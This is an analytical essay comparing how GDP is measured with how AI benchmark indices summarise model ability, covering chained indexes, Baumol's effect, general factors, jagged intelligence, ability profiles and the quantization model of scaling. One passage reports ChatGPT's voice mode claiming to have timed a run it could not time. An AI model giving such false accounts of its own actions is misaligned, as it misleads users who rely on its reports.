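US real GDP has grown about sixfold since 1960. Wentworth (2021) argues in a widely read blog post, *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, that this seems far too low. He had a laptop, a smartphone, noise-cancelling earbuds, a music streaming service and an internet connection. He guesses that in 1960 the equivalent of any one of them would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income, if anyone could have made it at all. On that basis, real GDP should have grown by a factor of hundreds.

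His explanation is that statisticians value past output at recent prices. In his example, the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion. All the transistors in the world in 1960 would be worth almost nothing at today's prices, so an enormous increase in their number would add little to measured growth. He concludes that "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized", such as housing.

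He illustrates this with apples and brass. Both start at $1 a unit, and people buy three units of each. Then somebody discovers a much better way to make brass, its price falls to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units. The price and quantity of apples stay the same. Real GDP triples when measured at the old prices but grows by only 36% at the new ones.

Official US figures, however, have been chained since 1996 rather than using recent prices for the whole period, and nearly all the rich countries in the OECD now chain theirs too. Wentworth acknowledges that his graph of US growth came from chained figures, but says he tried chaining and reached much the same conclusion.

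But chaining greatly changes the results in the examples. For apples and brass, even a single Fisher step gives about twofold growth, well above 36%. In the food-and-chips economy, chained growth is 2.2-fold, and it would have been only 1.2-fold if chip output hadn't grown. Most of the measured growth therefore came from the good whose price fell a thousandfold.

A chained index weights each good by how much people spend on it. A falling price doesn't reduce a good's weight if people buy enough more of it. The price of equipment and software, for example, fell quickly relative to other prices in the second half of the twentieth century, largely because of better semiconductors, yet their share of spending rose in Jones's figures.

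Other readers of Wentworth's post thought that a cheap good *should* have a low weight. When transistors were scarce, people used them for important jobs such as running banks and planning space missions. Many of today's extra transistors help people watch short videos. The price fell partly because one more transistor is now worth less to its buyer. Wentworth's calculation at 1960 prices also assumes that the country could have paid those prices for everything. A businessman in 1960 might have swapped a hundred houses for one smartphone, but the country didn't have enough houses to buy everyone a smartphone at that price.

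Suppose everyone needs a medical device that costs $100 a year, and then a pill that costs one cent a year replaces it. The treatment is 10,000 times cheaper, but each person is only $99.99 a year richer. Treating this as a 10,000-fold improvement in living standards would be silly.

This is a good argument against using 1960 prices to measure how much better off people are, and Wentworth accepted it in an update. He still prefers those prices for judging how strange the present would look to somebody from 1960.

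But the argument doesn't make real GDP a good measure of how much better off people are either. Market prices show what one more unit is worth, not what people would lose if they had none. The pill may save as many lives as the device did, although spending on it is tiny. Products such as search engines have no price for their users.

Wholly new goods are also hard to account for in GDP. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) mentions the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836. No amount of the goods available then could make up for the lack of a cure.

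One commenter imagined a pill that adds thirty healthy years to people's lives. People would gain the same thirty years at any price, but the effect on GDP would depend on how the pill was priced. If it started out very expensive and gradually got cheaper, it would raise GDP a lot along the way. If a company sold it for almost nothing from the first day, it would add little to GDP directly and might ruin much of the healthcare industry, so real GDP could fall.

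So Wentworth is right that a sixfold rise in GDP is a bad guide to how much technology has changed, but wrong to describe official real GDP as mostly a measure of what technology hasn't changed. He also argues from this that smooth GDP growth is not evidence against a sudden jump in AI, but that is a separate dispute about what any smooth total can hide.

### Baumol's effect

His description fits better when people no longer spend much on goods that have become cheap. This is part of what economists call Baumol's effect. Playing a string quartet still takes four musicians about as long as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker can make many times more than before. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking better-paid jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people still want about as many concerts, a growing share of spending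 goes to them.

Growth can then slow without any sector slowing. Suppose people in the computers-and-oranges economy eventually have most of the computing they want, and the share of spending on computers falls from a half to a tenth. Computer output still grows by 10% a year, but real GDP grows by 1% a year instead of 5%.

The size of this effect depends on how much more people buy when the price falls. In the food-and-chips economy, people bought a thousand times as many chips at a thousandth of the price, so spending on chips didn't change. If they had bought only a hundred times as many, the share of spending on chips would have fallen from 9.1% to 0.8%, and the Törnqvist index would show 1.5-fold growth instead of 2.1-fold for the same fall in price.

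New goods can have the same effect. Suppose people become so rich in everything available today that they spend 99% of their income on some new pleasure whose output isn't growing. Even if the output of everything else doubled every year, real GDP would grow by no more than about 1% a year. Yet people would be better off than before the new pleasure existed, since they chose to spend their money on it. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, says it would be great to have a single number for prosperity, but argues that real GDP is a strange one. In principle, technology could advance vastly faster with little change in real GDP growth.

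It is also hard to tell from steady GDP growth what is growing. Many theories explain it by assuming that the quantity, quality or variety of goods grows exponentially. Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, models an economy in which the same number of new goods appears in every period. He finds conditions under which measured real GDP keeps growing without exponential growth in any of the three. The growth comes from how the new goods' prices and quantities change after people start buying them. GDP can therefore grow exponentially even when the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not, much as the same AI progress appeared as a line on the ECI and a curve in METR's time horizons.

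### Two contested summaries

Robert Klitgaard compared IQ with GDP per head when he introduced a lecture by James Flynn. In *Contested Summary Measures* (2007), he points out that people argue about both numbers in the same way. Some treat the number as if it fully defined something important. Critics complain that it is inaccurate, incomplete and misused, and some seem to think it is nothing. Yet it correlates with other things people care about, so it must be "something".

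Klitgaard had tried to build a better measure of national progress than GDP per head. He used data on what the US Declaration of Independence calls life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Across 69 countries, these were the correlations with the logarithm of GDP per head:

| Measure | Correlation with GDP per head |
|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.86 |
| Healthy life expectancy | 0.79 |
| Economic freedom | 0.76 |
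| Civil liberties | 0.73 |
| Years of education | 0.69 |
| Political liberty | 0.64 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.40 |

When he combined the measures into one index, it ranked countries much as GDP per head did, and the correlation between the two was about as high as measurement error allowed. He thinks IQ is similar. It correlates at perhaps 0.9 with g and fairly well with later success at school and work, though it isn't the same thing as memory, knowledge or speed of thought.

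Klitgaard's figures also show that countries have something like a general factor. Of the 28 correlations among his eight measures, which include GDP per head, 27 are positive, and the exception, between education and life satisfaction, is −0.06. The average is 0.57, so a single total would account for at least 62% of the variance, more than the first component usually accounts for in human mental tests. People might call this factor "development" and argue about whether it is a cause or only a summary, as psychologists do about g.

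GDP per head therefore has two uses, which need different justifications. As a measure of output, it would be just as valid if rich countries were no healthier or freer than poor ones. As shorthand for how well a country is doing, it depends on its correlations with health, freedom and other measures. The weakest is with life satisfaction, where GDP per head accounts for only 16% of the variance. These correlations compare different countries at roughly one time, so, like the correlations between IQ subtests, they can't show whether the other measures will improve when the total grows.

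AI composite scores can likewise be used to summarise results on the tests they include or to predict performance on untested tasks. A score that summarises the test results accurately can still be a poor predictor of performance on other tasks.

GDP and the ECI are also built in similar ways. Economies stop making some goods and start making others, and benchmark developers likewise drop old tests and add new ones, so both kinds of index need some overlap to compare distant dates. A chained index compares two years using goods that people bought in both, and the ECI compares two tests using models that took both. Statisticians also have to decide how much of a price rise reflects better quality, since a new laptop isn't the same product as one from twenty years ago. Test questions raise a similar problem because some are harder than others.

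Each time BEA moved the base year, its figures for past US growth changed. Steindel reports that the move from 1982 to 1987 prices cut estimated average growth for 1982 to 1988 by 0.3 percentage points a year. Chaining stopped this, though BEA still revises its figures when better data arrive. The ECI values of old models can still change.

Governments find GDP useful despite its obvious gaps. Trammell and Jones say GDP growth may be "hugely misleading" about living standards, but ask whether a poor measure might be better than none. For many purposes it probably is. A country whose real GDP falls by a tenth in a year has a serious problem, whichever index its statisticians use. An AI index can be useful in the same way for identifying large differences between models.

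### Prices and correlations

The comparison fails most clearly over the weights. BEA illustrates its formulas with fruit:

| | Apples | Price of apples | Oranges | Price of oranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | $0.20 | 30 | $0.10 |
| Year 2 | 20 | $0.25 | 20 | $0.20 |

Real output rises by 20% at the first year's prices, by 6% at the second year's and by 13% on the Fisher index. Whether it rises at all depends on the prices used as weights. There were 40 pieces of fruit in both years, so real output wouldn't have changed if apples and oranges had cost the same. It would have fallen if oranges had cost more than apples.

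The weights are prices, which reflect shoppers' choices rather than BEA's judgment of what each fruit is worth. In the first year, one apple cost as much as two oranges and shoppers bought some of each, which suggests that an extra apple was worth roughly two extra oranges to them. Prices also put everything in a common unit, because a dollar's worth of apples can be exchanged for a dollar's worth of oranges. Klitgaard notes that each country's GDP uses its own prices, so it reflects the tastes of people who live there.

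AI composites have no such prices or common unit, so if a new model is better at mathematics and worse at writing, somebody has to decide how many points of one make up for a point of the other. Artificial Analysis chose its weights by hand, as did Hendrycks and colleagues. The ECI's statistical model gives more weight to tests that separate models sharply, whether or not anyone needs the skill they measure.

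In principle, researchers could borrow a method that government statisticians use for computers. Hedonic price indexes use the prices of many products to estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as extra memory. Researchers could similarly compare the prices of AI models with their scores on different tests, and estimate a price for skill at coding or mathematics.

Estimating a price for each ability would be hard to do well, because developers sell all of a model's abilities in one package and the best models tend to be better at nearly everything. The correlations that make a single score informative would also make it hard to tell which ability customers were paying for.

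GDP doesn't require sectors to be correlated. If a drought halves the harvest while chip factories double their output, statisticians can add up the results as usual. They weight farming by what people spend on food, even if harvests are uncorrelated with the rest of the economy. In a factor analysis, such a sector would have a loading near zero and contribute little to the general factor, however much people spent on it. A general factor consists of what the scores have in common, so without correlations it would have nothing to measure.

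The fact that GDP also adds up unlike things therefore isn't enough to defend AI indices. They have to rely on correlations because they lack the prices that let GDP do without them. When the correlations are strong, the choice of weights hardly affects a ranking, so the lack of prices matters little.

It weakens claims about the speed of progress much more. Output of both food and chips rose in the invented economy, so every method shows growth. But the estimates range from 1.3-fold to 92-fold, even though all of them use actual prices from that economy. Chaining narrows the range only because prices are available for every year in between. Correlations between AI benchmarks can't replace those prices, because they don't determine how much a gain on one test is worth compared with a gain on another.

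### Cheap goods and saturated benchmarks

Developers of AI indices often drop saturated benchmarks, which looks a lot like Baumol's effect. Chips can lose weight in GDP as manufacturers get better at making them. Similarly, comparisons of the best models no longer include GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, because those models do so well on it. In both cases weight shifts to whatever is still difficult, so a reader who looks only at the latest weights may underestimate how much has already changed.

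In a chained index, the growth that chips contributed in earlier years stays in the total even if people later stop spending much on chips. A weighted average of test scores loses earlier gains when its makers replace the tests, which is why scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index aren't comparable. The ECI is closer to a chained index in this respect, because a saturated test stays in the data and still helps measure the gaps between older models, though it has little influence on the estimates for the newest ones.

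Goods and benchmarks lose weight for different reasons, however. A good's share of spending falls because of buyers' choices, and its price partly reflects what one more unit is worth to them. A benchmark loses weight when it has no questions left that the best models get wrong, which doesn't show that further improvement would be worthless. Going from 99% to 99.99% reliability could matter more to a hospital than all the earlier progress, but a test with a few hundred questions can't measure it. Chip output has no equivalent of a maximum score, so statisticians can keep counting it however cheap chips become.

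Statisticians also keep counting cheap goods. If chip production collapsed, the price of chips would rise sharply, and their weight in GDP would probably rise too. But a new model's score wouldn't change if it became worse at something that an index no longer tests.

The new weight may also go to different places. Under Baumol's effect, spending moves towards sectors that are slow to improve, provided people still want what they produce. This tends to slow GDP growth. When benchmarks are replaced, designers tend to choose tasks that current models fail but the next ones might manage, and they need answers they can grade. A task that is hard to grade, or on which AI makes no progress for years, may therefore never get into an index. Leaving such tasks out could make AI progress look faster.

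## What a single score leaves out

A single score takes no account of the tests it leaves out, and it loses information about the tests it includes, because very different results can produce the same total. How much it loses about the included tests depends on how much of the variance in their results the general factor accounts for.

Across the ten benchmarks that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, the factor accounted for an average of 75% of the variance in scores. On a task with that share, the other 25% is variance around the score that the factor predicts. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, so a model's actual score typically differs from its predicted score by half of the task's standard deviation. If these differences follow a bell curve, 95% of actual scores fall within about one standard deviation (1.96 × 0.5) of the prediction.

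If the task's standard deviation is 20 percentage points and a model's general score predicts 60%, its actual score could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Accounting for three quarters of the variance removes only half of the uncertainty, because variance is measured in squared units:

| Variance the factor accounts for | Standard deviation left over | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | ±2.0 |
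| 50% | 0.71 | ±1.4 |
| 75% | 0.50 | ±1.0 |
| 90% | 0.32 | ±0.6 |
| 99% | 0.10 | ±0.2 |

Some tasks are harder to predict than the average suggests. A benchmark with a loading of 0.76, about the lowest in Haznitrama and colleagues' data, shares only 58% of its variance with the factor, so the prediction range widens to ±1.3.

Some of what a single score leaves out is noise. According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points when somebody repeats a test with identical prompts, and by more than 5 when they use different testing software. But inconsistency can matter to users. On an easy picture version of the hidden-token search, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 out of 1 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38, and somebody who relied on the model for this kind of task would care about that spread as much as the average.

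### When the leading models are nearly level

A general score is least informative about the leading models, which are the ones people compare most often. Suppose a general factor accounts for 75% of the variance in task scores among all models. Suppose also that the standard deviation of general scores among the leaders is a fifth of that among all models, while task scores typically differ from those the factor predicts by the same amount in both groups. Among the leaders, the factor then contributes 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.03 to the variance and everything else contributes 0.25, so the factor accounts for only 11% of the total.

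The same assumptions give the chance that the model with the higher general score also does better on a particular task:

| Lead in general score (standard deviations) | Chance of doing better on one task | Expected losses on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 89% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 4.5 |

The general score reliably distinguishes a current model from one several years older, but for two current rivals it is barely more accurate than chance.

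According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. Arena ratings resemble chess ratings, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time.

### Jagged intelligence

In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, introduced the term "jagged intelligence" for AI models that solve complex mathematical problems but fail at very simple ones. His example was a model that couldn't identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. In *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2026) traces the image to a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks that AI does easily and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty that it can't do.

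Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities, he said, are "all highly correlated and improve linearly all together, from birth to adulthood" (quoted in The Indian Express). The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that being good at one thing often predicts being good at similar things in people, but not in AI.

The AI Index reports that by 2025 the best models had overtaken human experts on GPQA Diamond's science questions. But on ClockBench, which has 720 questions about pictures of analogue clocks, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which led the Arena at the time, read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

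Models also fail at some simple reasoning in words. In February 2026 people began asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there to be washed, but in a test that R&D World describes, 42 of 53 models said to walk. A later study of six open models found that the short distance influenced their answers at least 8.7 times as much as the purpose of the trip. IBM replied that the problem was partly the question's ambiguous intent.

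These failures are compatible with the correlations between benchmarks, because correlations ignore the average score on each test, as the Flynn effect showed. The first component usually accounts for more of the variance in AI benchmarks than in human mental tests, so by this measure AI models are less uneven than people. But a general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it doesn't capture jaggedness, which is how far their abilities as a group depart from the human pattern.

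Mitchell's claim is therefore right when we compare AI models with people, but not when we compare models with one another, since a model that does better than others at science will probably do better at coding too. Karpathy's contrast needs a similar correction, since successive AI models have also improved at most things together, as children do while growing up.

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weights models text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. The models repeated lists of nine digits correctly 75% of the time, compared with 33% for people. But they repeated three digits backwards correctly only 61% of the time, compared with 96% for people. The digits stayed visible to the models, so this wasn't a fair comparison of memory, but that makes their failures on three digits more surprising.

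Similar scores can also hide different errors. One of the 13 tasks shows a series of letters and asks whether each matches the one two places earlier. People wrongly reported a match for 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, and the models for 33%. The models' stated confidence was also a worse guide than people's to whether they were right. In a separate task where they could bet high or low on each answer, 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. Anyone deciding which answers to check needs to know how reliable a model's confidence is, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

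### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Some of the best-known gaps have closed quickly. The ARC-AGI puzzles were the standard example of a test that was easy for people and hard for AI, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original set and 90.4% on the harder second one, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses puzzles that resemble small video games without instructions. An average person can solve all of them, while the leading AI systems at first couldn't master any. Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July.

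OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claimed a score of 99.9% on the same test in September. For that result, the model ran with software that included memory-management features OpenAI had designed. With the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models, Astra scored 62.7%, still double what Opus 5 had scored six weeks earlier.

Clock reading has improved more slowly. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the top score, 13.3%, when ClockBench launched. The benchmark's scores were later revised, and that model's is now 18.9%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6% on the revised scale, still about 40 points behind people. Astra and Opus 5 have come out since, so the gap may have narrowed.

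The AI Index describes an attempt by Fu and colleagues to improve how well models read clocks by training them on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When they confused the hour and minute hands, they also became worse at judging which way the hands pointed. Reading a clock combines several small visual skills, and more training on the same kind of picture didn't make the models reliable at combining them.

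Fixing a well-known failure is weaker evidence of general progress than it seems, because developers have a reason to fix failures that spread online and no such reason to fix ones that nobody has noticed. Some failures also come from a missing tool rather than a lack of intelligence. When ChatGPT's voice mode claimed to have timed a run that had lasted seconds, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that it had no tool for starting a timer.

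### Which decisions one score can support

A single score is enough for rough rankings and for tracking progress over several years, because differences in general ability are then much larger than the score's errors on individual tasks. It also gives a useful first estimate of how a model will do on a benchmark it hasn't taken. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* aims only for rough estimates of this kind, which could save the cost of testing every model on every benchmark.

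A general score can't establish that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability. Suppose that a biology skill becomes dangerous at two standard deviations above the average model, and that the general factor accounts for 75% of the skill's variance. A model then has about a 1% chance of reaching this level if its general score is one standard deviation above average, and about a 30% chance if its general score is two above. A regulator could use the score to decide which models to test first, but a 30% chance leaves far too much uncertainty to either ban a model or clear it. The chance could also be much higher if a developer had trained the model specifically in biology.

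In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the best case for tracking general ability anyway. They argue that a higher baseline of general ability makes dangerous peaks in particular abilities more likely. Planning a biological attack, for instance, takes both reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a model with only one narrow talent might not manage it. This is a good reason to treat a high general score as a warning, but a low score isn't reassuring, because a model that is weak overall could still help a person who supplies the skills or knowledge it lacks.

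A single score is also a poor guide to whether AI can do a whole job. The AI Index reports scores of 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from a company that supplies data to AI developers, uses 50 complete tax assignments like those professionals do. The best model passed 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which is one point below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, passed 4.8%.

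A model that is fairly good at every step of a long assignment can still fail most of the time. If an assignment has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole assignment correctly only 11% of the time. Raising its accuracy to 90% per step would more than triple that success rate, to 35%, while the same improvement on separate questions would raise the average score by only ten points.

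AI models show a similar drop in science when they move from answering questions to doing research tasks. The best models outperform chemists on average on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, but score below 20% when replicating astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, another test of scientific work, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with PhDs scored 83.5%.

The economist Alex Imas points out in The Indian Express that most jobs consist of many tasks, so automating some of them may leave workers more time for the rest. Pocket calculators were much faster than accountants at arithmetic but didn't replace them. Morris and colleagues hypothesise that jagged systems will tend to complement workers in the same way, while smoother ones might have little effect until they became cheap enough to replace people all at once. If they are right, two systems with the same average score could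 affect employment very differently.

### Predicting from one dimension or several

If different abilities matter for different decisions, several scores should predict performance better than one. How much better depends on how strongly tests of the same kind correlate with each other. In the earlier example of two verbal and two spatial tests, those of the same kind correlated at 0.6 and those of different kinds at 0.3. An unweighted total of three tests predicts 27% of the variance in the fourth. Using the best possible weights, which favour the test of the same kind as the fourth, raises this to 38%.

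For AI models, dividing tests into conventional subjects adds little to a general score. The median correlation between Epoch's benchmarks is 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. With those correlations, the plain total of three tests predicts 63% of the variance in a fourth, and the best weighting of the three predicts 67%. The better weighting narrows the 95% range for a model's score on the fourth test only from ±1.19 to ±1.12 standard deviations. These results are approximate because Epoch reports rank correlations.

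Hou and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on their 13 tasks, which they had sorted into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning. They left out one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, at a time and predicted its score on each task from the first principal component of the other twelve tasks. Then they added the family's results on other tasks in the same group to see whether the predictions improved. For comparison, they considered all 600,600 ways of dividing the tasks into groups of the same sizes. The psychological groups had no reliable advantage over random ones.

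This counts against borrowing categories from human psychology, but it doesn't show that one dimension is enough. The models' scores shared two dimensions, and the larger was closely tied to size. With only 23 families and two or three tasks in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest advantage.

Other studies support keeping a few dimensions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that its table of scores was "effectively rank-2", meaning that two numbers for each model and two for each benchmark reproduce most of it. The table mixes developers' own results with independent ones and over-represents popular models and benchmarks. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (2026) used head-to-head comparisons to estimate a rating for each model in each category of task. Three components accounted for about 95% of the sum of the squared ratings.

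Each extra dimension can capture a real difference between models, but it has to be estimated from the same limited data, and a bad estimate makes predictions worse. With only a fifth of the comparisons available, *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* used three components instead of rating each category separately. This adds a small approximation error but greatly reduces random error. When a new model has only three or four results, a single score may predict better than a detailed profile, even if the profile would be better with complete data.

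The test by Kearns is less informative about this choice than it looks, because both methods that beat model size, Kearns's factors and principal components, used five dimensions. Much of the difference between them came from one task, putting events in chronological order, where the squared errors were 5.9 and 10.1. Without that task, the averages are 0.89 for Kearns's factors and 0.99 for the principal components, compared with 2.35 for model size alone. The method used to extract the five dimensions hardly seems to matter.

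The strongest evidence for several dimensions is still the success of the four-axis version of the ECI. But that version covered people as well as AI models, so it doesn't show that the models alone need more than one axis.

### Profiles instead of a total

An alternative to a single number is a profile, with a separate score for each ability. In 2025 the OECD introduced indicators that rate AI on nine scales with five levels each. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, handling objects, and robotics. These include physical abilities that text benchmarks leave out and where AI still has large gaps. The AI Index reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. The OECD ratings depend on expert judgement, and the OECD hasn't tested them by predicting new results. They also describe the state of AI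 as a whole, so they can't help somebody choose between two models.

ADeLe, a method that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2025, predicts whether an AI model will answer a new question correctly. It rates each question on 18 scales, which measure how much the question requires things like attention, quantitative reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. An AI model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A statistical model then makes the prediction from the new question's ratings. These predictions were better than those of programs trained on the wording of the questions, especially for unfamiliar kinds of task. However, this doesn't show that 18 scales predict better than one general score for each AI model and one level of difficulty for each question.

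ADeLe rates individual questions, so it might succeed where Hou and colleagues' groups failed. Two questions in the same mathematics test can make very different demands, which a label for the whole test doesn't show.

Morris and colleagues propose measuring each ability against people. They subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the standard deviation among people, cutting off extreme values at, for example, 3 in either direction. The spread of the results is the model's "jaggedness index". They illustrate it with just two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the original ARC-AGI puzzles:

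| | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

Gemini 3 Pro is better at both mathematics and the puzzles, and it is less jagged because it improved more on the puzzles. But the tests' maximum scores limit both results. Full marks would give 2.50 for mathematics and 1.57 for the puzzles, so a model that got everything right would still have a jaggedness index of about 0.47, and any model close to full marks would look fairly smooth. The mathematics baseline consists of people who entered a demanding competition, and the same models would look more jagged if it consisted of ordinary adults.

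The index is a single number, so it doesn't show which abilities are strong and which are weak. A model that was very good at hacking and poor at poetry could have the same jaggedness as one with the opposite strengths. Morris and colleagues therefore want people to read the index alongside the full profile.

There are at least three ways to choose which abilities to measure. Cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning give a manageable list of about ten to twenty, but the list may leave out skills that people don't have, and nobody has established that these abilities predict practical performance. Practical skills such as coding and writing are easier to interpret, but there are too many of them. A US government list has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. Categories based on how people actually use AI are closest to its economic effects, but they change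 over time and always lag behind the latest models.

Long lists of scores are impractical because too much data is missing. Scoring Ho and colleagues' 179 models on all 232 work activities would take 41,528 results, even with only one test for each activity, but they had only 1,324. The lists also go out of date quickly. One that recorded Opus 5's weakness on ARC-AGI-3 in July would have been a poor guide to the best models by September.

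Even with a complete profile, readers have to choose the weights themselves. A hospital or a software company can choose weights that suit its own work, which is an advantage over an index with fixed weights. But a reader with no particular use in mind may count the wins or average the scores, which produces another composite. Comparing many abilities also produces false differences. Ten abilities make 45 pairs, so even if a model were equally good at all ten, about two of the pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5% significance level.

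An easier compromise is to publish the general score together with the tests on which a model did much better or worse than the score predicts. Most models would need only a few exceptions, and a blank would mean nobody had run the test. Developers and testers would still need to add the human score for each test, because a weakness that all models share, such as difficulty reading clocks, wouldn't appear as an exception.

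## Whether a smooth total means smooth change underneath

A model's general score is only a rough guide to how it will do on a particular task. It can be an even worse guide to how suddenly AI will become able to do it, because abilities that each appear suddenly can add up to a total that rises steadily for years.

Suppose an index is the average of 100 abilities, each scored 0 if absent and 100 if present. Each ability switches from absent to present in a random month of a 100-month period, independently of the others. About 12 abilities appear in a typical year, so the index rises by about 12 points, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 3 points. On a chart, the index would look like a fairly straight line, although no ability improved gradually.

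The line is less straight close up. On average one ability arrives each month, but in about 37 of the 100 months none does.

A forecaster could use this index to predict the total but not any single ability. After 50 months about half of the abilities are still missing, and about 12 of them will arrive in the next year. A particular missing ability has only a 24% chance of being among them. When it does arrive, the index rises by one point, as in an ordinary month, so nobody could tell from the index which ability arrived.

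These abilities would even seem to share a general factor, because differences in release date alone can create one. If a developer released a model every month, the average correlation between abilities across models would be about 0.47, and the first principal component would account for about half of the variance. So a large general factor among models released at different times is not evidence that their abilities improved gradually or together.

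The line is smooth because there are many abilities, each has a small weight, and their timing is independent. Without any one of these conditions, the yearly gains vary much more:

| Abilities in the index | Average yearly gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal abilities | 12 | 1 |
| 100 equal abilities | 12 | 3 |
| 10 equal abilities | 12 | 10 |
| 100 equal abilities that arrive in ten groups of ten | 12 | 10 |
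| 100 abilities, one of which has 30% of the weight | 12 | 10 |

The last case is the most likely to mislead a forecaster. The index gains about 8 points in most years, which looks like a reliable trend, but it gains about 38 in the year when the heavily weighted ability arrives.

### When one part is very large

Economists have studied the same problem in GDP. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, asked how much of the ups and downs of a whole economy could come from events at single firms, such as a strike or a successful product. If all firms are equally volatile and their fortunes are independent, the volatility of the total is

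σ(total) = σ(firm) × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth, and s₁ to sₙ are the firms' shares of the total. With 100 equal firms, each share is 0.01 and the square root is 0.1, so the total is 10% as volatile as a single firm. If one firm has a 30% share and the other 99 divide the rest equally, the total is about 31% as volatile as a single firm, and nearly all of that volatility comes from the large firm.

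If all firms are the same size, this formula makes individual firms look irrelevant to GDP. A typical large firm's productivity growth has a standard deviation of about 12% a year. In an economy of a million equal firms, independent shocks of that size would move GDP by only 0.012% a year, while GDP actually fluctuates by around 1%. Economists had therefore usually looked for causes that affect everyone at once, such as wars, inflation or policy changes.

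But firms vary greatly in size. In the United States, the sales of the 50 largest have averaged 24% of GDP. Gabaix shows that when sizes are this unequal, the volatility of the total shrinks roughly with the logarithm of the number of firms, not with its square root, so a million firms reduce it by a factor of about 14 instead of 1,000. He estimates that events specific to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in GDP growth. The effect can be greater in a small country. In 2000, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth.

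Gabaix also explains why the number of parts can be misleading. If Walmart doubles its number of shops, its growth doesn't become steadier, because the new shops depend on the same decisions as the old ones. Ten coding benchmarks may similarly behave like one large benchmark if the same change in training improves all of them.

His formula gives a rough idea of how much an AI index can smooth out changes in test scores. If scores on the nine tests in version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index moved independently, the index would be about 35% as volatile as a single test, the same as an average of eight equally weighted tests. Scores on different tests tend to rise together, so the real index should be less smooth.

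### Sudden skills in a neural network

Neural networks may also improve smoothly overall while individual skills change suddenly. Researchers use loss to measure how well a language model predicts text. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. As networks get larger, their average loss falls along a power law, so each doubling in size removes about the same percentage of the loss that can still be removed. Yet some skills seem to be missing from small models and present in larger ones.

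Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed an explanation for both facts. It has three assumptions:

1. Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which a network has either learned or not. The researchers call them quanta.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. How often text requires each quantum follows a power law. The k-th most common one comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive number.

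The avoidable loss comes from text that requires quanta the network hasn't learned yet. Adding up the frequencies of everything after the n-th quantum gives

L(n) − L(∞) ∝ n^(−α)

L(n) is the average loss after the network has learned n quanta, and L(∞) is the loss that would remain even if it had learned them all. If α is 1, the second quantum comes up a quarter as often as the first, and the third a ninth as often:

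| Quanta learned | Share of cases that need a missing quantum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 39% |
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

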